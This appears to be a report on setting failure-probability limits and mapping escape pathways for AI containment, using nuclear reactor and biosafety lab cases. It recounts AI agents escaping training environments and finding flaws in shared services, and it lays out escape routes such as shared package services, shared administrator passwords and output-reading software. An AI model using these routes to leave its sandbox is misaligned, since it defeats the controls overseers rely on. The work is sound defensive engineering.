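### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after NRC's statement, a relief valve stuck open at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had found this sort of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, more important than the big pipe break. Although NRC had just partly disowned the study, it was a good guide to the kind of accident to expect, whether or not its frequency estimates were accurate.

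The containment held, and the health consequences were minor. Hydrogen burned inside the building and raised the pressure by about 1.9 bar, less than half the roughly 4 bar the building was designed for. Nobody had specified a hydrogen burn as a design load, but the building was strong enough because its designers had provided for a pipe break.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards credited the containment at Three Mile Island with protecting the public, but added that later research had identified a broad range of more severe loads. The containment's success therefore does not show that the surrogate accident was good enough. New rules after Three Mile Island included a minimum design pressure of 45 pounds per square inch (about 3 bar) for some plants.

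### How likely is a containment to fail?

The 1990 study, NUREG-1150, estimated the chance that each of five containments would fail early in a meltdown, meaning before or soon after the molten fuel broke out of the reactor vessel. Early failure is more dangerous because radioactive particles have less time to settle out of the air inside the containment, and people nearby have less time to leave.

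| Plant | Type of containment | Mean chance of early failure after core damage | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zion | Large, dry | About 1% | Molten fuel ejected at high pressure; steam explosions |
| Surry | Large, kept below atmospheric pressure | About 1% | Same |
| Sequoyah | Ice condenser | 12% | Pressure when the vessel fails, largely from burning hydrogen |
| Grand Gulf | Water pool (Mark III) | 50% | Burning hydrogen |
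| Peach Bottom | Water pool (Mark I) | 56% | Molten fuel touching the steel shell |

All five had met the same pipe-break criterion.

Each percentage comes from comparing two uncertain quantities, the load and the strength. The analyst multiplies the probability of each possible load by the chance that the containment is too weak for it, then adds up the results. Suppose 90% of meltdowns produce 3 bar and 10% produce 7 bar, and the containment has a 0.1% chance of failing at 3 bar and a 30% chance at 7 bar. The overall chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the rare high load. Surry was similar. Its containment had about a 30% chance of failing in an extreme case, with a large hole in the vessel and much of the core ejected at high pressure, but a chance of a few percent or less in the much more likely cases. In most accidents, the cooling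 system would lose pressure before the vessel failed.

Nobody had data from real meltdowns to set these probabilities, so the NRC asked experts to estimate the pressure rise at Surry and the pressure at which the building would fail. Computer simulations informed their judgement but could not replace it, because each run relies on one particular model being right. Some results depended heavily on a single disputed mechanism. When the analysts assumed molten fuel could not melt through the shell at Peach Bottom, the chance of early failure there dropped from 56% to 20%.

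Strength also depends on conditions. The median failure pressure of Peach Bottom's inner containment was about 10 bar when the steel was cool and about 3 bar at 650°C. A single pressure rating would not show that difference, much as the ratings of Piper Alpha's firewalls did not indicate how the walls would behave in an explosion.

Some accidents also bypass the containment, and a thicker wall would not prevent these releases. If a tube breaks in a steam generator, where reactor water heats a separate water circuit, radioactive material can escape through relief valves on the steam line. At Surry, the NRC found this kind of bypass somewhat more likely than early containment failure under load.

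The five plants differed much less in the total frequency of early releases. The two with water-pool containments had weaker last barriers, but their estimated core damage frequencies were low enough to make early releases about as rare as at the others. If those estimates are right, the weaker containments are acceptable. But these two plants relied most on very low core damage estimates, which are the hardest to check. NRC warned readers to treat any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year with caution, because events outside the study could dominate at that level.

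### A strength requirement without an accident frequency

US practice uses three benchmarks.

| Quantity | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Containment failure, given core damage | 1 in 10 |

The figure for core damage frequency is the same as the Norwegian criterion for offshore platforms. Multiplying it by the conditional probability of containment failure gives the figure for large early release frequency. A large early release is one big enough and soon enough to kill people nearby before they can get away. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* is part of the guidance that applies the two frequencies to proposed changes at existing plants.

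These benchmarks are stricter than NRC's underlying safety goals. In EPRI's example, a plant just meets the release benchmark of 1 in 100,000 per year, and a severe release would give a nearby resident a 1.5 in a million chance of early death. The resident's yearly risk is then 1.5 in 100 billion. NRC's goal for early deaths is about 5 in 10 million per year, more than 30,000 times higher. NRC had also considered a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for any large release, but its staff concluded that they could not develop the guideline as proposed (NRC 1998).

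The third benchmark, the conditional containment failure probability, is the most useful when data are thin. It is the containment's probability of failure on demand (PFD), with a meltdown as the demand, rather than a yearly frequency. If all core damage accidents turn out to be ten times as frequent as expected, releases also become ten times as frequent, but the containment still meets or misses its benchmark as before. A designer can therefore work on the building without first settling how often cores melt.

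The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had recommended the 10% figure in 1987 as a hedge against uncertainty in the risk calculations. It argued that if every calculation were accurate, only the overall safety goals would matter and a separate target for the containment would be pointless.

The NRC's staff later proposed about the same figure for new designs. According to Taylor (1992), in *The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences, and the Definition of Containment*, the commissioners approved it in June 1990 as a basis for guidance but refused to make it a requirement, and they insisted that it should not discourage accident prevention.

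That last condition addresses a flaw in the measure, which can get worse when a plant becomes safer. Suppose a plant has 10 core damage accidents per 100,000 years. Nine are mild, with a 5% chance of containment failure, and one is severe, with a 55% chance. The expected number of releases is 9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.55, or 1.0, so the conditional probability is 10% and the plant just passes. The owner then prevents eight of the nine mild accidents. Expected releases fall to 0.6, but only two accidents remain, so the conditional probability rises to 30% and the plant fails. The benchmark can be applied without knowing the total frequency of accidents, but it requires knowing the mix of mild and severe ones, and it only makes sense alongside a limit on the total.

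Applicants could also propose an alternative without probabilities. The staff's version required a metal containment to stay within a stated stress limit for at least 24 hours after core damage began, and to keep preventing uncontrolled releases after that. An engineer can check this with a structural calculation, but someone still has to specify the loads. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted NRC to specify them. Its 1991 proposal would have replaced the single pipe break with eight challenges, including hydrogen explosions, molten fuel damaging the structure, and the slow build-up of steam. The committee expected a containment designed for a wider set of challenges to cope better with unforeseen accidents.

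### What Fukushima added

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high hit the site, which was prepared for about 6 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical switchgear and most of the batteries, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

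If each reactor had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, three particular reactors would all melt down in the same year about once in a trillion years. But the flood caused all three meltdowns, making them practically a single event. It also defeated backups that looked diverse. Three of the plant's 13 emergency generators were air-cooled and did not need seawater pumps. One kept running and saved units 5 and 6. The other two were intact but useless because water had reached their switchgear.

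Risk analysts already knew about this kind of weakness. NUREG-1150 had noted that all four diesels at Peach Bottom depended on one cooling-water system, so an earthquake that disabled it would stop them all. At Grand Gulf, however, the analysts left out common-cause failures of all three diesels because the third had a different design and was in a different place. That omission is reasonable for a manufacturing defect but less so for a flood, which can reach engines of any design.

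The three Fukushima reactors that melted down had Mark I containments, the type at Peach Bottom. These are small, so hydrogen released in a meltdown raises the pressure more than it would in a larger containment. If a meltdown released 500 kg of hydrogen at 150°C, the gas would add roughly 0.2 bar in 50,000 cubic metres, about the size of Surry's containment, and about 1.1 bar in 8,000 cubic metres, about the size of a Mark I. Steam adds more pressure once the suppression pool is too hot to condense it. Pressure in the Fukushima containments rose above the design value, and all three leaked.

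Hydrogen then exploded in the upper part of three reactor buildings. NUREG-1150 had concluded that burning hydrogen would not threaten a Mark I containment, because operators fill it with nitrogen and a fire inside would lack oxygen. This was correct for the inside, but NUREG-1150 also predicted that a Mark I under excess pressure would leak mainly past its lid into the hall above, which was full of air that would let hydrogen burn.

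The NRC staff had issued a plan for improving these containments in December 1987, and by 1990 they were moving to require strong vent pipes that could release pressure deliberately. Fukushima had such vents, but the operators struggled to open the valves without electricity or compressed air. The main American response, called FLEX, is meant to maintain cooling and containment integrity with protected equipment inside the plant, portable pumps and generators, and more equipment from off site if necessary. With portable equipment, nobody has to predict exactly what will disable the permanent equipment, but the portable equipment must survive the same event and crews must be able to connect it in time.

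### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs work at one of four biosafety levels. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describe the levels in a joint manual. Staff choose a level based on how easily the germ infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a treatment exists, and what work they plan to do. Level 3 adds features such as inward airflow and self-closing double doors. At level 4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through sealed cabinets.

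A biosafety level is a set of barriers that experts consider suitable for a class of hazard. Nobody calculates a yearly release frequency to assign one, so a laboratory can apply it without accident data. The disadvantage is that a level does not correspond to a particular risk. A laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments will generally stay at the same level, although it has roughly ten times as many opportunities for an accident.

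The packages can be adapted to a particular hazard, such as foot-and-mouth disease. The virus rarely infects people, but it spreads extremely easily among cattle, pigs and sheep, and an outbreak can close a country's export markets. American laboratories that keep infected livestock use an agricultural variant of level 3. Because a cow is too large for a safety cabinet, the room itself is the first barrier, and its walls, drains and air filters must meet standards that don't apply to an ordinary level 3 room.

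### The Kansas estimates

The US Department of Homeland Security planned to build such rooms at the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an old laboratory on an island off New York. The new site is in cattle country, and Congress required a risk assessment before releasing construction money.

The department's 2010 assessment put the chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside at nearly 70% over 50 years, with losses of $9 billion to $50 billion. A committee of the National Research Council (part of the US national academies, unrelated to the nuclear regulator) reviewed the work and found large gaps, such as too little attention to routine cleaning of the rooms that house large animals. It concluded that the true risk could be considerably higher.

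The department then strengthened the design and repeated the assessment. In 2012 it estimated the chance of a release over 50 years at 0.11%, down from 70%. Assuming a constant rate, the estimated frequency fell by a factor of nearly 1,100, from about 1 release in 42 years to about 1 in 45,000 years.

In principle, a redesign could achieve this by adding to every pathway a fully independent barrier that fails 1 time in 1,000. The improvement would be much smaller if the same tired technician maintained both the new and old barriers.

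The second National Research Council committee considered the assumed rates of human error too optimistic and poorly supported. It also thought that the assessment understated the amount of virus available for release and dealt badly with dependencies between failures. The committee acknowledged improvements over the first assessment but did not accept the very low probabilities.

Both committees suspected that the true risk was higher than the estimate they reviewed, but neither could offer a better number. The redesign probably made the laboratory safer, since it added real barriers, but how much safer is unknown. The size of the drop in estimated risk reflects the assumptions more than the building.

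### Pirbright

An actual release occurred in England in August 2007, when cattle on a Surrey farm caught foot-and-mouth disease. The strain no longer circulated in animals, but laboratories a few miles away at Pirbright were using it. A government research institute and a commercial vaccine manufacturer shared the site, and the manufacturer grew far more of the virus.

Investigators led by HSE could not prove which route the virus took, but they considered one by far the most likely. Waste water from the site went through a first chemical treatment that did not reliably kill all the virus, then through underground pipes to a final treatment plant. The pipes were old and leaky, tree roots had damaged them, and manholes were unsealed. After heavy summer rain, contaminated water probably reached the soil, and construction vehicles carried mud out past the farm. The disease eventually reached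 eight premises.

The virus escaped through the drain, though the air filters, airlocks and changing rooms may all have worked perfectly. The final treatment came at the far end of the pipe, so the pipe could carry live virus on an ordinary day. That made it a containment barrier, but the people responsible had maintained it as plumbing. They knew that it needed work, and the organisations on the site had disagreed about who should pay.

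An event tree that began with a failed air filter would have missed this route. The steam generator tubes at Surry present the same problem in a reactor, but the analysts had included the bypass in their event tree and could see that it mattered.

### Choosing a strength when data are thin

The conditional benchmark for containments transfers most directly to AI. A developer that cannot estimate how often its models will try to leave their environment can assume that one has made a sustained attempt and require the remaining barriers to hold at least 9 times in 10, or 999 times in 1,000. The requirement stays the same whether attempts come once a week or once a decade. As with reactors, it has to accompany some limit on total escapes, because if models make hundreds of attempts a year and each has a 1 in 10 chance of success, one will soon escape.

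A reactor core contains a known amount of zirconium, which limits how much hydrogen it can produce. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards suggested expressing the hydrogen load as a percentage of that limit. Nobody knows of an equivalent limit on the skill of the next AI model, so developers have to judge what load to assume.

Fixed requirements and calculated risks also work better together than either does alone. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They argue that AI should do the same, but that firm guarantees about how current models will behave are hard to give because the models are opaque. Guarantees about a barrier, such as a sandbox or a network filter, are easier to give because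 engineers design the barrier and can inspect it.

The laboratory cases suggest that when a developer has little data, it helps to list every possible escape route before estimating any probabilities. The list should include connections that staff regard as routine infrastructure. At Pirbright, inspecting the drains would have been more useful than a better estimate of filter reliability. At Kansas, reviewers could identify the weak assumptions long before anyone could state the release frequency.

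## Setting the tolerable frequency of an escape

A developer that requires its barriers to hold 9 times in 10 still needs a limit on how often escapes happen overall, called the tolerable frequency. Calculation can show what a given limit implies, but someone has to choose the limit and the outcome it covers.

### Which outcomes need a limit

An escape attempt that stops at the developer's own network is less serious than an escape. An agent that escapes might do little damage, or it might seriously harm people who have never dealt with the developer. The worst harm is irreversible, such as copies of a model spreading to machines that nobody can find and shut down.

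Limiting only the worst outcomes would leave a large gap. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm. An agent could break into an outside company every month without causing harm on that scale. Each grade of outcome therefore needs its own limit, as in this illustration for one developer:

| Outcome | Limit per year | Average interval |
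|---|---|---|
| Agent defeats an inner barrier but stays inside the developer's perimeter | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Escape | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Escape that seriously harms outsiders | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Escape that causes irreversible harm | 0.000001 | 1 million years |

From here on, the worked example uses the second row, at most 1 escape in 1,000 years of operation, or 0.001 a year. This figure is illustrative and is not based on any estimate of the harm an AI escape would do. It matches HSE's benchmark for an offshore refuge and is ten times looser than the Norwegian criterion for platforms.

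A developer that only just meets the escape limit also meets the limit on serious harm if no more than 1 escape in 10 seriously harms anyone. If the developer cannot support that claim, it has to tighten the escape limit to 0.0001, because it has little control over what an agent does after it escapes.

The limit on inner barriers is also the only one that a developer can check by counting breaches. If independent breaches occur at the limit of 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 1 in 200, so a developer that sees two is probably over the limit. Escapes are too rare for this test, because a decade without one has a 99% chance at the limit of 0.001 a year and still a 61% chance at 0.05 a year, fifty times the limit.

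Actual escapes can still show that a developer's escape rate is far above the limit. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If the true rate were 0.001 escapes a year, the chance of two or more independent escapes in one year would be about 1 in 2 million.

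### Per year, per run or per agent-hour

Industries state their limits in different units. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

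The unit matters a great deal for AI because developers run many agents. If a developer starts 200,000 runs a year and each lasts 5 hours on average, its agents run for a total of 1 million agent-hours a year.

| Limit as stated | Escapes allowed per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million per agent-hour | 1 |
| 1 in a million per run | 0.2 |
| 1 in 200 million per run | 0.001 |
| 1 in a billion per agent-hour | 0.001 |

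Even a limit of 1 in a million per run would allow this developer an escape every five years, 200 times more often than the worked example allows. To meet the yearly limit, the developer would need the same limit per agent-hour that aviation uses per flight-hour.

A limit per hour makes sense for airline passengers, who face the risk only while flying. The people an escaped agent might harm face the combined risk of every run, so a yearly limit protects them better than a limit per run, which would let their risk double whenever the developer doubled its runs. The staff who approve individual runs still need a figure per run or per hour, and they have to recalculate it as the volume grows. If runs double to 400,000 a year, for example, the limit per run has to fall from 1 in 200 million to 1 in 400 million.

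Dividing the yearly limit evenly also assumes that all runs are equally dangerous. A test of a new model's hacking ability probably carries far more risk than a routine coding task. If the developer reserves half the yearly limit for 200 such tests, each can have an escape probability of up to 1 in 400,000. The other 199,800 runs share the remaining half, which allows each a probability of about 1 in 400 million.

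The developer also has to decide what counts as one escape. If 100 agents get out through the same flaw before anyone closes it, that could count as one escape or 100. The formula for a pathway gives the average number of escapes, so the worked example counts 100. This is the stricter choice, because a flaw that many agents can use adds more to the total.

### Sharing the limit among pathways and developers

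The yearly limit covers all escape pathways together, so each pathway can have only part of it. With five known pathways, the developer could allow each one 0.00018 escapes a year and keep 0.0001 in reserve for pathways that nobody has listed, like the drain at Pirbright. The frequencies for each pathway can be added even if the pathways share a weakness, because average numbers of events add up whether or not the events are independent. But multiplying the failure probabilities of barriers along one pathway can give the wrong answer if those barriers share a weakness.

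Equal shares are only a starting point. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, points out that quantitative estimates allow a risk budget that balances safety against cost. If one of the five pathways is very expensive to reduce below 0.0005 a year, the developer can reduce the other four to 0.0001 each and stay within the same total of 0.0009.

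The same arithmetic applies to the whole industry. As Caputo and colleagues observe, society accepts the risk from all AI companies collectively. If ten developers each just meet a limit of 0.001 escapes a year, the total is 0.01 a year, or about a 10% chance of at least one escape in a decade. A government that wanted 0.001 for the whole industry could limit each of the ten to 0.0001. It could instead divide the total in proportion to agent-hours, but then the largest developers would get most of it, and every new company would reduce everyone else's share.

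Some developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk rise without anyone noticing. If each release may be 20% riskier than the last, the tenth release after the first can be about six times as risky as the first. A fixed limit on the yearly frequency of escapes prevents this drift.

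### Who should choose the limit

In ordinary safety engineering, the organisation responsible for a hazard, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). An AI developer is poorly placed to decide alone how much risk of escape to accept, because it gains from running the agents while outsiders bear much of the harm. Ziosi and colleagues mention a standard technique, risk-bearing capacity, that makes this problem worse. It measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals, and a rich company could survive an escape that ruined several others.

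Caputo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, without regulation, AI companies were being left to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They suggest surveying the people affected, or inferring what people accept from the risks they already take. Surveys seem better, because someone who drives to work has chosen that risk and benefits from it, so their driving is weak evidence of what they would accept from a stranger's AI agent. Touzet and colleagues outline a division of labour in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

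### What AI developers use instead

Caputo and colleagues propose quantitative risk tiers, categories of expected harm that determine in advance which precautions a system needs. Each boundary between tiers would be a certain chance of a certain harm. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They give no period for these percentages, which matters because a 1% chance per release is about 11% per year for a company that releases a model every month.

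They also doubt that loss of control can be usefully quantified, because its possible outcomes vary so widely. For risks that cannot be quantified, they recommend tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions below it. The grades from inner breach to irreversible harm are tiers of this kind, and a developer could use them to set precautions even without agreed frequencies.

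Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger precautions once a model can do certain things. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds do not indicate how likely or severe the harm is, which makes the precautions hard to calibrate. In offshore terms, a capability threshold describes the load on a wall but does not specify how often the wall is allowed to fail.

European rules have not changed this practice much. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, as Touzet and colleagues note, and a draft from March 2025 also called for risk tiers. OpenAI's framework, written partly to meet the Code, has three tiers for loss of control, based on how autonomous a model is and how well it can deceive. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection. OpenAI adds a safety margin by treating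 a model as having crossed a threshold if the company cannot rule that out. But its criteria for accepting the remaining risk include no probability or yearly frequency, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

No AI developer appears to have published a numerical limit on how often its containment may fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities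 and access, and an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the decision.

### Absolute rules

A developer can also forbid an outcome outright. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) states that the company must always be able to stop a frontier model from getting unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet. The company now trains its frontier models offline, on stored web content. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI as saying that its infrastructure must enforce the boundary even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts". This resembles a design basis threat, but the phrase does not specify how much skill, time or computing power the attempts involve.

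Absolute rules have practical advantages. An inspector can check whether a connection exists without knowing how often agents try to use it, and nobody can use an optimistic estimate to justify an exception. Removing a connection also eliminates the pathway through it, and Feakins and colleagues describe eliminating a hazard as the first line of defence, ahead of reducing its likelihood or severity.

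A developer can adopt a rule and still have barriers that don't satisfy it. After the July incident, OpenAI cut many of its training environment's connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own agents attack the system, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access (Business Standard). OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. The environment is probably safer, but finding flaws in nearly every service gives little reason to believe that none remain.

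The rule also does not cover every escape. An agent that can reach only one outside machine has escaped, but it arguably lacks "arbitrary" access to the internet.

With a frequency limit, the developer can work out how far to reduce whatever risk is left, which the absolute rule alone would not show. If 20 services remain connected and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an agent out, the total is 0.02 escapes a year, 20 times the limit in the worked example. To meet the limit, the developer could remove 19 of the services, make all of them 20 times less likely to let an agent out, or do some of both.

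Touzet and colleagues argue for combining firm guarantees with probability estimates, and this approach suits containment well. A firm rule can cover what engineers can inspect, such as whether the training cluster has a live internet connection, and a frequency limit can cover the chance that an approved design fails anyway. A design is rejected if it has a forbidden connection or if its calculated escape frequency is too high, as 0.02 would be.

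### If the worst outcome has no upper bound

Feakins and colleagues raise a more fundamental difficulty. Risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. They write that the severity would appear to be infinite if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of human extinction or total disempowerment. Any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so 0.001 escapes a year would be no better than one a day, and setting a tolerable frequency would make no sense.

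Their answer is the British principle that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. A risk owner may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is sensible for ordinary hazards but does not fully answer the objection. If the severity were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate to even the smallest improvement, so the owner could never stop.

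Assigning infinite severity to a catastrophe makes it impossible to compare options by expected loss. A sandbox that fails 1 time in 10 and one that fails 1 time in a million would both have an infinite expected loss. So would switching off the agent, if another developer's agent might cause the same catastrophe. Yet nobody would be indifferent between the two sandboxes. Anyone who prefers the second is comparing probabilities, as someone setting a frequency limit also does.

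Treating the severity as enormous but finite gives more guidance. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If 1 escape in 10,000 led to extinction, a limit of 1 escape in 1,000 years would correspond to an average of 0.001 × 0.0001 × 8 billion, or 800 deaths a year. Getting the average below one death a year would require a limit of about 1 escape in 800,000 years. The developer could instead keep the limit of 1 in 1,000 years if it showed that fewer than 1 escape in 8 million would lead to extinction. The illustrative limit on irreversible harm, 1 in a million years, would be far too loose if that harm were extinction, because it would mean an average of 8,000 deaths a year. People who also count the loss of future generations would want much lower limits.

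Frequency limits are therefore still meaningful given this objection, but they depend on what an escaped model could do. Odds of 1 in 8 million may be believable for a model that could barely keep itself running on outside machines, but may not be for a much more capable one. A developer could use capability tiers to decide which frequency limit applies. At some level of capability, the limit might be so low that no test or calculation could show that the barriers meet it, and the developer would then have to leave the model switched off. Caputo and colleagues similarly rule out deploying any system whose risks its developer cannot reduce to an acceptable level.

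## Mapping the escalation pathways and placing the barriers

A limit of 0.001 escapes a year covers every route out of a facility, including any its designers never recognized as routes. An analyst therefore has to identify the routes and count the barriers on each before deciding how strong those barriers must be. This step depends mostly on an accurate list of which machines can contact which others, and needs hardly any failure data.

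### The example facility

From here on, the worked example is a closed environment where a developer trains and tests AI agents. Each year the agents make 200,000 runs that use tools, for example to run code or search stored documents. Three barriers in series separate each run from the internet: the run's own sandbox, a virtual machine that contains the sandbox, and a network perimeter around the whole facility that blocks traffic to the outside. OpenAI names the same three layers in its account of the research systems it restructured after July 2026, so the layout is realistic, but the numbers are only illustrative.

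In the simplest version of the facility, a run has no network connection. The agent works on files inside its virtual machine, and staff collect the results when the run ends. The event tree starts with a sustained attempt to leave and branches at each barrier. Let f be the number of attempts a year, and let s, v and p be the chances that the sandbox, the virtual machine and the perimeter fail, each given that the agent has defeated the barriers before it.

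| Sandbox | Virtual machine | Perimeter | Where the agent ends up | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Not reached | Not reached | In its sandbox | f × (1 − s) |
| Fails | Holds | Not reached | In control of its virtual machine | f × s × (1 − v) |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | On the facility's internal network | f × s × v × (1 − p) |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Outside (escape) | f × s × v × p |

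The four frequencies add up to f because every attempt ends in one of the four outcomes, so summing them is a useful check on a tree with dozens of branches. The two middle rows are precursors, but they differ a lot in seriousness because an agent on the internal network can look for other ways out that this tree does not contain.

### Minimal cut sets

An event tree follows one route at a time. To compare routes, engineers list the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that produce the unwanted outcome. The simplest version of the facility has only one such set, because an agent can escape only if the sandbox, the virtual machine and the perimeter all fail.

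Cut sets do not include the order of the failures. If an engineer opened the perimeter for maintenance last month and forgot to close it, one of the three failures has already happened, and the next attempt needs only two more to succeed.

Writing out the logic also exposes shared weaknesses. Suppose one administrator password controls both the virtual machines and the perimeter, and an agent that has left its sandbox might find it. Let S, V and P stand for the failures of the three barriers, and M for the agent getting the password:

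Escape = S and (V or M) and (P or M)

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: S-V-P, S-V-M, S-M-P and S-M. The analyst removes S-V-M and S-M-P because S and M alone are enough. The minimal cut sets are therefore {S, V, P} and {S, M}. The second set means that an agent needs only two failures to get past the three barriers shown on a drawing of the facility.

### How a shared service shortens the path

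Few real runs are as isolated as those in the simplest version. An agent that writes code needs software packages, and staff need logs to see what it did. Developers usually provide both through services that all runs share. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI says it disabled internet access for some tasks but gave sandboxes access to a third-party service so that models could install certain packages.

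Suppose the example facility adds a package service, which downloads software from the internet whenever a run asks for it. The sandbox and the virtual machine let these requests through because engineers configured them to, and the perimeter lets the downloads through for the same reason. An agent that takes control of the service can then reach the internet although none of the three barriers has failed. With R for the takeover of the service:

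Escape = (S and V and P) or R

The new minimal cut set is {R}, so the shortest path now requires one failure instead of three. In the extreme case where all 200,000 runs included a sustained attempt, three independent barriers could meet the yearly limit if each failed about 1 time in 585, whereas the package service alone would have to fail no more than 1 time in 200 million.

The facility can delete a sandbox and its virtual machine after each run, but a shared service keeps running, and any damage that an agent did to it remains. A later agent may therefore complete an escalation that an earlier one started. An agent that controls the service may also be able to interfere with every other run that uses it.

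An analyst can find other routes by tracing where a run's output goes. A model usually runs on a separate cluster, and only its commands run in the sandbox. Software outside the sandbox has to read those commands and pass them on, and a flaw in that software would let an agent bypass both the sandbox and the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the company's stronger isolation requirements to such software. People can also carry output across a barrier, for example when a researcher copies an agent's code to an internet-connected laptop and runs it there.

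| Route out of the facility | Failures needed for an escape |
|---|---|
| Straight through the barriers | Sandbox, virtual machine, perimeter |
| Package service with its own internet connection | Package service |
| Logging service without an outside connection | Logging service, perimeter |
| Software that reads the agent's output | That software, perimeter |
| Shared administrator password | Sandbox, password |
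| Agent's code on a researcher's laptop | Review of the code |

A large facility has too many services for anyone to trace the routes by hand. The analyst can assign a length of 0 to each permitted connection and 1 to each barrier that the agent must defeat, then use a computer to find the shortest route from a run to the internet. If that route has a length of 1, the agent can reach the internet if a single barrier fails. However, the search misses shared weaknesses. It would count the virtual machine and the perimeter as two barriers even if one password opened both.

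### Zones and the connections between them

Offshore platforms separate their main areas with walls or distance, and computer networks can do something similar with zones. A zone is a group of machines that can contact each other freely but other groups only through a controlled connection. The example facility might have one zone for runs, one for shared services, one for the controls that start virtual machines and set perimeter rules, and one for the few machines that contact the internet.

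Zones help only if few connections link them. Ten zones have 45 possible pairings, and somebody has to justify, configure and check each connection that the facility permits. A forgotten connection can let an agent move between two zones as if they were one, even if the design drawing shows them as separate.

The developer can split the package service into a store and a downloader in separate zones. Runs can read the store, but it has no outside connection. The downloader fetches packages from the internet, and no run can contact it. Staff approve each package before it moves from the downloader to the store. An agent that takes over the store still has to get past the perimeter or through the link to the downloader, so an escape now requires two failures. The split adds delay and upkeep, since an agent that needs an unusual package has to wait for it or do without, and someone has to keep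 the store up to date.

Packages travel inward, so the developer could load the store through hardware that passes data in only one direction. Logs are harder to secure because they travel outward and an agent can influence what they contain. A one-way link would stop the logging service from sending commands back to the runs, but it would not stop harmful data from reaching the service. The logging service therefore needs to be in a zone without internet access. Staff who want to read the logs from home need a further barrier between that zone and their connection.

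The developer could also divide the runs into ten groups of 20,000, each with its own copy of every service. An agent that took over one copy would reach at most a tenth of the runs. But this would do little to reduce the escape frequency, because all ten copies have the same flaws. Engineers would also have to maintain ten times as many machines.

Passwords and permissions need the same treatment as network connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers tests of AI agents' cyber abilities, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. In the example facility, separate credentials for the virtual machines and the perimeter would remove the cut set {S, M}. Short-lived credentials would leave the cut set in place but give an agent less time to use any it found. With these measures, staff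 have to log in more often, and more automated jobs break when a credential expires.

These measures share a minimum requirement that no single failure should open a path to the outside, which means every minimal cut set must have at least two members. This requirement is easy to check and worth insisting on, because claims about a single barrier are often wrong and a second barrier limits the damage if they are. But it is a poor measure of safety. Two independent barriers that each fail 1 time in 10 satisfy it and let out 1 attempt in 100, while one barrier that fails 1 time in 1,000 violates it but lets out a tenth as many.

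### Near the agent or at the perimeter

A barrier close to the agent acts while the agent still controls very little. If a sandbox fails, the agent gains one virtual machine, and staff who notice can repair the flaw while two other barriers still contain the agent. A developer that relied on the perimeter alone would get no such warning, because the first breach would be an escape.

The sandbox has to let the agent do its work, though, which limits how strict it can be. It also adds overhead to all 200,000 runs. Abdollahi and colleagues, for example, measured a loss of network bandwidth from their virtual machine controls. Monitoring adds overhead too, and OpenAI estimates that its own uses roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power for running models rather than training them) that it monitors.

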